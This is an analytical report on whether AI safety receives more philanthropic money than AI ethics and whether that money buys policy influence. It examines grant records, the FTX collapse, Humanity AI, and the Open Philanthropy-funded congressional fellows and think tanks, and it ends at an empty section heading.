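# Evidence on funding and policy influence in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

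## What critics say about money in AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety are communities of researchers and advocates concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. AI ethics deals with present harms, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and loss of privacy, while AI safety tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Many people in AI safety worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Since late 2022, prominent ethics researchers have argued publicly that the safety community has far more money than theirs, and that this money buys influence over research and policy.

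### The two communities and their funders

AI ethics and AI safety both draw on older scholarship about technology and engineering safety, but they began to take formal shape only in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Ethics researchers gathered around two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the safety community's earlier origin to an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. In 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of AGI. At that time the field depended on modest gifts from a few private donors.

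Larger sums came with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members came to rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and quickly became the field's main funder. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Another EA funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, made grants from February to November 2022, when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

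### Gebru's essay and the replies

The best-known version of the complaint is Timnit Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which Wired published on 30 November 2022, within weeks of that collapse. Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her over a 2021 paper she co-wrote on the dangers of ever larger language models.

Gebru wrote that many effective altruists have concluded that the most pressing problem in the world is stopping an AGI from exterminating humanity. The movement's career service, 80,000 Hours, listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. She argued that billionaires then funded this cause, and named seven, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

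Gebru cited several examples of funding for AI safety. Musk, Thiel and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives started, raised $704 million. Most of that came from EA billionaires, according to Gebru, a claim that can be checked against investment records. EA grants for "community building" were used to recruit students on major campuses, where EA chapters taught classes on AI safety. A safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised FTX Future Fund as its sponsor and offered $100,000 in best-paper awards, an amount Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline.

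She concluded that "research priorities follow the funding". She argued that OpenAI's release of its model GPT-3 set off a race to build larger systems, which spread hateful text, disinformation and stereotypes while their makers spoke of benefiting humanity. The harm, she said, fell on people in marginalised groups. She offered Te Hiku Media as an example of a different approach to technology. It built language tools to revive te reo Māori under a data licence that puts benefit to Māori first.

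The essay counts investment in companies that build AI together with grants for research on AI risk. Gebru combined them because, on her account, the same beliefs drive both, but this means that her "AI safety" money includes funding for the products she objects to. Her claim that other work loses out is the least developed step in the argument, because she gave no figure for ethics research and said almost nothing about who went without funding, though she wrote at length about who funded AGI.

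In one discussion on their main web forum, effective altruists replied with more irritation than detail, and nobody checked any figures. The member who reposted the Wired essay there proposed a database of "misinformation targeting EA" but listed no errors in the essay. One commenter thought rebuttal a waste of time. Another accepted that Gebru had made a good case about harm to marginalised communities but disputed one factual claim, that investors' financial interests had captured safety research. This commenter suggested that the best way to disprove it was to work on the harms she had raised.

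That reply only partly addresses the criticism. Gebru wrote of money "in support of an ideology with billionaire adherents", which is a charge about conviction more than greed. Her later co-author Émile Torres was blunter in the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), saying that the profit motive explains at most half of how the leading AI companies began. Torres thinks the donors and founders sincerely believe what they say, and considers that the problem.

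Defenders of the donors argue that people fund what they already believe in, so a large grant does not show bad faith. The history partly supports them, since Yudkowsky's institute was working on AI risk more than a decade before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes EA's dominance of safety funding partly to the movement's early start on the problem. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) The same article reports that people in the field generally handle their overlapping ties to funders and AI companies in good faith, though the ties still create the appearance of conflicts of interest. But I think good faith has no bearing on how much influence a donor has, because a billionaire's money can crowd out other work whether or not the billionaire is sincere.

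### How grants built a field

Gebru asserted that research follows funding. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of information studies, tried to show how this happens in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. The study grew out of work with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, whom Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) names as Ahmed's collaborators. It examines four ways the AI safety community makes and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

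The four reinforce one another. A computer science student joins a campus reading group, meets the same arguments on the forums, takes career advice that ranks AI risk near the top, and goes to work for an AI company or a policy organisation while still reading and posting on the same forums. Prizes and grants draw in outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research, and that the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what project was behind it. Ahmed also described forum posts in which members advised one another to play down links to EA.

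In 2022, Ahmed wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year. By 2024 it was, in Ahmed's words, "bigger than ever", although the Future Fund no longer existed. The institutions may have outgrown any single donor, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and public alarm about AI would probably have enlarged the field whoever was paying. The study describes a mechanism well, but it did not examine the ethics community in comparable depth, so it does not show whether grants, fellowships and conferences have a similar effect there on a smaller budget.

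### The complaint reaches Washington

Gebru's essay is about research and products and hardly mentions lawmakers. Lawmakers became central to the criticism in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into AI fellows in congressional offices whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. A month earlier, several civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, had held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, considered this loose alliance far "outgunned" by the money, influence and zeal on the other side.

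"Outgunned" is Politico's paraphrase of Raji, whose quoted words are about organisation: "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," and therefore "much more coordinated". The following year, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society made a similar point to Hendrix, saying that his own side lacked coherence as well as money and attention.

Much of the dispute depends on whether Congress can address both catastrophic risks from AI and its other effects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has a short attention span for technology and that "we get one shot". On this view, a group that gets lawmakers to focus on the end of the world delays action on bias and privacy for years. A spokesperson for RAND, a think tank with large Open Philanthropy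 grants, responded that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

Critics were still making this complaint in September 2025, when the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published Müller and Spielkamp's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The paper accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but holds that EA and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions) "receive outsized resources". It also argues that warning about superintelligence has no near-term cost for a company, because either the system stays under control and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter, whereas rules on present harms would cost the company money now. In UCLA DataX's undated interview *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the AGI view gets "far more funding" than work on everyday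 harms, and points to philanthropic money that places journalism fellows in major newsrooms.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who favours little or no regulation, made a similar charge in November 2025, when he was advising the White House on AI. He accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, Fortune (2025) reported. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. That gap could have many causes, and a poll of attitudes cannot show whether Open Philanthropy's funding was one of them.

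### Three claims inside the complaint

Gebru, Raji and the others tend to run three claims together:

- **Funding asymmetry:** AI safety receives much more money than AI ethics.
- **Access:** the money buys a hearing with policymakers.
- **Displacement or capture:** the access pushed present harms off the agenda, or served AI companies.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. A well-funded field might spend all its money on laboratory research and have no contact with lawmakers. Its fellows might work in many congressional offices, and Congress might still pass no legislation, or pass a privacy law anyway.

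The critics' testimony is good evidence that they have a grievance, and Raji, who attended a Senate forum on AI, can report on how the other side organises itself. The testimony is weak evidence of the amounts spent. Ahmed says "far more" without giving a figure. Metcalf told Hendrix that EA and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but gave no source. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy, but this covers one funder on one side and comes from a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum that safety researchers use. The critics also rely on one another. Ahmed's study and a paper by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same journal issue, which Metcalf co-edited, and AlgorithmWatch cites Politico.

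Most critics of money in AI safety are describing a field they do not work in. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, is an exception. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. Scholarship on the divide has not settled the dispute over money either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists funding among the scarce resources the two communities fight over, but its evidence is 3,555 research papers, 95.4% of which do not engage with the tensions between the camps. It leaves the institutions and incentives to sociologists and anthropologists.

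Grant records are the obvious way to test the funding asymmetry, provided the counts for both sides cover the same years and use the same boundaries. Those boundaries are hard to draw. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple definition that counts any project aiming to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Under that definition, ethics research would be safety research, and there would be no asymmetry to measure. The counts also depend on whether an investment in Anthropic is safety funding, as Gebru's essay implies, and on whether to include public science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, which Metcalf sees as a natural funder of work on AI's social effects.

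The useful records on access show who pays a fellow's salary, which office the fellow works in and what the fellow does there. They also include grants to think tanks whose staff testify before Congress. A fair test also needs a comparison with other privately funded fellowships and with corporate lobbying, because a small programme can look very large in isolation.

Displacement is the hardest to show, because it requires some account of what lawmakers would have done about bias, surveillance or privacy without the safety community. These issues already had some policy attention. Campos and Schiff credit AI ethics with "unusual success" in winning it, and note that government documents on AI commonly devote long sections to ethics. Whether the safety community's access to lawmakers served AI companies is a separate question, and the two sides have made opposite predictions about one relevant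 policy, a licensing regime that would require companies to get government permission before developing the most advanced models. Raji told Politico that only a few firms could cope with licensing and that it would entrench them. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules put special costs on companies with vast resources and spare smaller ones, and called it "misguided" to think that the group or its funders were after money. The companies' lobbying on actual bills is better evidence than either prediction.

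## What grant records show about each side's funding

Grant records confirm that AI safety had more funding than AI ethics in 2025 and 2026, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as ethics funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, while Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations concerned with AI's effects on people, has promised an average of $100 million a year. In 2026 the gap grew to about ten to one. Gebru and Raji made their complaints in 2022 and 2023, when the sums were much smaller and the records less complete.

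### The main safety funder

The $336 million figure that AlgorithmWatch quoted comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which Stephen McAleese compiled from funders' grant databases and updated in January 2025. He counted work on risks from advanced AI and left out fairness, privacy and effects on jobs. The figure covers Open Philanthropy's grants since 2017, including $46 million in 2023, and is roughly 12% of the funder's total giving.

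McAleese estimated AI safety funding in 2024 at $111 million across all the sources counted, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The next largest source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at $13.2 million. Most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and an OpenAI grant programme contributed about $10 million each.

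The funder's own figure for 2024 is more than twice as high. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is $168 million. Much of the difference is probably scope. The $168 million covers technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and recruiting people. The technical safety team gave only $46 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so the other $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding. (This $46 million has nothing to do with McAleese's identical figure for 2023.)

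McAleese also relied on public databases, which omit unpublished grants and may not yet include recent ones. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, so a grant that pays out over three years counts in full in the first year. Replacing the $63.6 million in McAleese's table with $168 million would raise the 2024 total for AI safety to about $216 million. The $168 million figure may still leave out some policy grants, since Coefficient Giving's description of it does not mention policy.

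Commitments then rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into starting new organisations. But in August alone the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it is moving quickly mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donors.

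Individual grants have grown too. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

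### FTX's grants and its stake in Anthropic

For most of 2022 the safety field had another large donor. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for artificial intelligence, worth $20 million in total, less than the fund spent on biological and other catastrophes ($30 million) or on effective altruism ($34 million). McAleese counted $32 million for AI safety, but that count runs to August, two months longer, so it is not a share of the $132 million. Some of the effective altruism money probably also helped the safety field, through student programmes like those Ahmed describes.

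FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and said the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), which summarised a Reuters report. Some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them. Others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to.

The managers of the bankrupt estate also sought repayment. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. That total includes FTX donations to nonprofits of all kinds. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several EA organisations, repaid all $26.8 million it had received, and BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. The deadline for new claims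 passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*. AI safety groups therefore kept less than the $32 million, but the totals do not show how much less.

Press reports often gave a far larger figure for FTX's funding. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, citing the New York Times, said FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. Unlike a grant, the investment bought shares, which the bankruptcy estate later sold at a profit. Counting the investment as safety funding would make FTX's contribution more than 16 times as large.

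Gebru's claim that EA billionaires supplied most of Anthropic's $704 million is correct, since FTX's $500 million investment is 71% of that sum, without counting any money from Moskovitz or Tallinn. But an ethics institute could not have applied for that investment.

### Ethics grants before 2025

Long-established foundations supported the best-known ethics groups. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased facial recognition, had received at least $1.9 million from donors including Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller. The Knight Foundation promised $30 million for an institute on ethical technology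 at Georgetown University. These figures are grants rather than annual budgets, and some cover several years.

One ethics programme seems to reverse the asymmetry in funding. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of MIT and Harvard, had raised $26 million by 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). McAleese cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million. On these figures, the initiative had raised nearly three times what the whole safety field spent that year.

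But according to the Chronicle's 2023 article, the initiative received the $26 million from 2017 to 2022. The two accounts are consistent if donors pledged the full sum at the start and paid it over six years. That would be about $4.3 million a year, or half of what the safety field spent in 2017. AI ethics had other funders, so it may still have had more funding that year, but the $26 million doesn't prove it.

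The grants to DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, Georgetown and the MIT and Harvard project total about $62 million. Open Philanthropy alone gave more than five times as much to AI safety from 2017. But the Chronicle named these grants only as examples, and its reporter, Kay Dervishi, wrote that philanthropists had committed "hundreds of millions" to ethical AI. Dervishi also used that label for "technology for good", so the larger figure may include grants that help charities use AI. Any ratio for the years before 2025 would therefore have to be based on either a short list of grants or a very broad category.

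### Humanity AI

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists five areas for the money: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Part of the money goes through a pooled fund, and the foundations give the rest directly as "aligned" grants.

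Much of this funding covers more than AI ethics. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the pooled fund's first awards, including $500,000 each for DAIR, the AI Now Institute (a policy group critical of the technology industry) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The fund gave the same amount to Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past, and to a project that helps colleges adopt AI.

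Little of the $500 million has visibly gone to grantees so far. The pooled fund's first round, in May 2026, totalled $8 million. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million, due 21 October. That call is for community-led projects in education, labour and culture. It excludes democracy and security, which would cover much work on surveillance and civil rights. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* also lists aligned grants, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security.

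The two sets of awards total $18 million, or 3.6% of the amount promised. The true share is higher because the other nine foundations also make aligned grants. Even so, the first grant for Tsimerman's institute was larger than the pooled fund's entire first round.

### Company and government money

Technology companies also pay for research on AI ethics, and foundation totals don't include this money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It drew on the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. The number rose to 32 when student funding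 and past employment, including internships, were counted.

This is a small sample from four elite universities, and the researchers could not determine the funding of another 16 professors with ethics papers. If none of those 16 had direct company funding, the share would fall to 39%. Professors who wrote about ethics were not unusual in receiving company money. Across the departments, 58% of professors working on AI of any kind and 52% of all the computer scientists had received it.

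The study recorded whether a professor had taken company money but not how much, so its findings cannot be used to compare the two sides' funding in dollars. They do show that academic AI ethics has also had wealthy backers. Gebru would be unlikely to see this as an advantage, since she founded DAIR to work "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence".

Governments have supported both sides. In the United States, the NSF and Amazon sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, as Abdalla and Abdalla note. The NSF also announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Britain's government favoured safety in April 2023 with £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. The government has also put £117 million into doctoral training in AI, but responsible AI is only one of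 several subjects the training covers.

### How the ratio moves

Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments are 3.5 times that amount for 2025 and 10 times for 2026. Both ratios change considerably with a wider or narrower definition of ethics funding.

| What counts as ethics funding | Ethics money per year | Ratio in 2025 (safety: $351 million) | Ratio in 2026 (safety: $1 billion) |
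|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Humanity AI | $50 million | 7 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| All of Humanity AI | $100 million | 3.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Humanity AI and OpenAI Foundation community grants | $150 million | 2.3 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| The above and the Gates and Ballmer programme | $217 million | 1.6 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |

The first row is for readers who do not count arts and education grants as AI ethics. The one-half share is only an illustration, because the foundations have not published a split.

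The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made $50 million in first-round grants to community groups, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share another $50 million. Recipients can use the money to explore how AI might help their own work, which is very different from research on bias or surveillance.

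The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders have promised $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, to build AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers, as the Associated Press reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Critics have long objected to automated decisions in criminal justice, so it would be odd to count this programme as funding for their side. The table's last row includes the money anyway, so it favours AI ethics about as much as a count of foundation money can, and safety funding is still higher in both years.

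Other adjustments would widen the gap. McAleese estimated that safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture cost about $32 million in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million). McAleese multiplied the number of safety staff by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. Adding $32 million would raise the 2025 ratio only from 3.5 to 3.8, but the companies have grown enormously since 2023 and their safety teams probably cost far more now. If it included these teams, a fair count would also have to add company staff who work on bias and privacy to the ethics side. The table also leaves out every safety funder except Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025.

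Spreading long grants over their full terms would narrow the gap slightly. Doing this for Redwood and Epoch would take a total of about $80 million off the 2026 commitments. A much bigger problem is that Humanity AI's $100 million is a yearly average of promised money, and the foundations may spend less in the early years and more later.

### Papers published by each side

Of the papers Roytburg and Miller collected from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 2,874 dealt only with safety, 2,959 dealt only with ethics, and 609 combined the two. If research followed funding as closely as Gebru suggests, the safety side should have published much more than the ethics side.

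The study sorted papers by keyword, after a language model had removed irrelevant ones, and it defined safety broadly. Its safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "existential risk", but also "interpretability", "testing" and "out-of-distribution", which are ordinary concerns in machine learning. Many of these papers probably received no money from EA donors. Universities and companies fund much of the conference research on both sides, and some of the largest safety grants go to training programmes and independent organisations that publish elsewhere.

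The choice of conferences also affects the balance. FAccT and AIES, the two main ethics conferences, supplied 1,349 of the papers. If nearly all of these were about ethics, safety led at the general AI conferences by roughly 2,800 papers to 1,600. The count excludes journals, where much social science on AI appears, as well as company reports and the online forums where safety researchers post their work. The papers stop in 2025, so they can reflect almost none of the money that Coefficient Giving has committed since its grants began to grow quickly.

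## Privately funded staff and think tanks in Washington

In 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for staff in several of the congressional offices that worked on AI, and it had given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks that advise Congress. Grant records and a tax return confirm this, so the claim that safety money buys access is largely true. It is much less clear that the access changed any bill. Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, did not identify a bill that one of these staff had altered. Two months later, Bordelon found that AI companies were also helping to pay for congressional staff.

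### How a private group can pay a congressional fellow

According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The Senate also requires that a fellowship mainly serve the fellow's education rather than the office's workload (Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 2021). The senator who hosts the fellow decides whether the fellowship meets this test, which is a weak check because the senator gains a free staff member. The office must also report every quarter who pays the fellow.

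Senate rules bar fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the "company or industry" that funds them, and House rules bar work that would benefit their sponsor even indirectly, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO is a watchdog group that sponsors congressional fellows itself.

POGO checked 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 from a fellowship programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and found that only 30% of the fellows had filed both required disclosure forms. The House did not require any such forms. Even a complete Senate form lists only the organisation that pays the fellow, not that organisation's donors.

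### Horizon's fellows and their funding

The fellowship at the centre of Politico's investigation began inside Open Philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran it as a consultant until he set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies, and two to Congress, where one joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and the other a Senate Commerce subcommittee. One of the ten worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Humanity AI now also funds.

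By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for the three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on to lead on AI legislation: Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

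Horizon's fellows worked in six congressional offices, a small number for such a programme. AAAS alone placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies that year. But few of the offices that took AAAS fellows probably mattered as much to AI legislation as those six.

The placements were also cheap. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Six of them would cost about $630,000 a year before training and benefits. The foundations that support AI ethics could easily pay that, so the difference in access is probably due more to Open Philanthropy's early decision to train policy staff than to the overall gap in funding.

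Politico could not establish how much Horizon had received after the initial grant. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said only that spending on the fellows was "in flux". Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, a tax return for the year to June 2023, gives part of the answer. Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, gave Horizon $11,837,990 that year. This brought the total to about $14.7 million, five times the amount in Politico's article. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift could have covered several years.

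The return also lists payments from the billionaire couple's foundation directly to fellows in the first group, including $59,025 to the one in Senator Heinrich's office and $85,538 to the one at the Senate Commerce subcommittee. These payments are consistent with Levine's account that Horizon began paying salaries only after it became a legal entity.

Horizon has since found other donors, though many are hard to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures supplied 39% of this. Another 46% came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for individual donors. Those donors could include Moskovitz and Tuna or people with no connection to them.

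On these figures, Metcalf's estimate of $10 million a year for congressional fellowships is too high unless EA-funded programmes other than Horizon were large. Horizon received about $10 million a year on average, but it also pays for fellows at agencies and think tanks.

### Grants to RAND and CSET

Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks than to Horizon. It granted RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Good Ventures Foundation's tax return lists these and two other payments to RAND, totaling $26.7 million in the year to June 2023. It describes all four only as "general support", so it does not show what the other $11.2 million was for.

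Matheny had previously founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019. Politico reported a second grant of $42 million in 2021, but the grant record shows that Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* dates that recommendation to August 2021.

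The $42 million figure probably comes from a CSET announcement that Open Philanthropy was increasing its grant by that amount and that CSET's total funding from 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant in January 2021, which may explain the difference of about $3 million. Either way, CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for its funding.

CSET gave the funder's network another route into government. By the time of the announcement, when CSET was less than three years old, its former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Zwetsloot had also worked at CSET, and said he got the idea for Horizon from his difficulty hiring technical people with policy experience.

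A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's existing harms. CSET's director argued that the large, flexible grant made the centre more independent, because researchers did not have to promise short-term results to a sponsor. That is an advantage over project funding, but a think tank with one dominant donor still has to keep that donor satisfied when the grant comes up for renewal.

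### Whether the fellows shared the funder's aims

Bordelon's article suggests that Horizon's fellows would promote Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophic risk. Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that it neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks nor directed them to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

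The programme's early documents show a closer connection. In 2021, Open Philanthropy advertised for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, or with relevant experience or expertise. It described managing those effects as one of its own top priorities. In a document last updated in August 2022, it said the programme would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later fellowship page omitted the language about shared interests.

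The funder looked for people who took its subject seriously, and said in writing that they did not have to agree with its conclusions. The programme would still tend to attract people who do agree, because those who think existential risk from AI is science fiction are less likely to apply for a fellowship described in terms of that risk.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing the fellows. This seems to conflict with the 2021 advertisement, which said that "we" would review applications with help from outside advisers and introduce fellows to hiring managers. Both accounts may be accurate, because Zwetsloot was running the programme in Open Philanthropy's name, but an applicant would have had no way to distinguish Zwetsloot's role from Open Philanthropy's.

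### Whether the fellows steered bills

Fellows certainly did legislative work. The 2021 advertisement told applicants for congressional places to expect to draft legislation and educate lawmakers. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices. But the offices that answered Politico described limited roles:

- Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides, and the senator decided policy.
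- Young's fellow had little to do with AI and mainly supported the senator's work on a biotechnology commission.
- The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee had since hired, worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding.
- The House Science Committee's fellow worked under its policy staff on priorities that included innovation and competitiveness.

Senate offices have an obvious reason to play down a fellow's influence. Still, Politico had no testimony or draft bill that contradicted them.

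Blumenthal's office comes closest to what the critics fear. Its fellow had worked at OpenAI, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. Blumenthal was then proposing a licensing plan. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on it, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry. Josh Hawley, a Republican, co-wrote the plan, and Politico did not report a Horizon fellow in his office.

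The best evidence of someone in the network promoting a specific policy is an email from Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist. On 19 April 2023, he sent a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, which later joined Humanity AI. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was not a RAND report, and that recipients should keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was unfinished. Alstott testified about existential risks to a Senate panel that September, and Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee.

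RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and that the 2023 grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott and Matheny may well have held these views before the grants, since both had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In that case, the grants could still have mattered by letting people who already favoured licensing spend more time on the subject.

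### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

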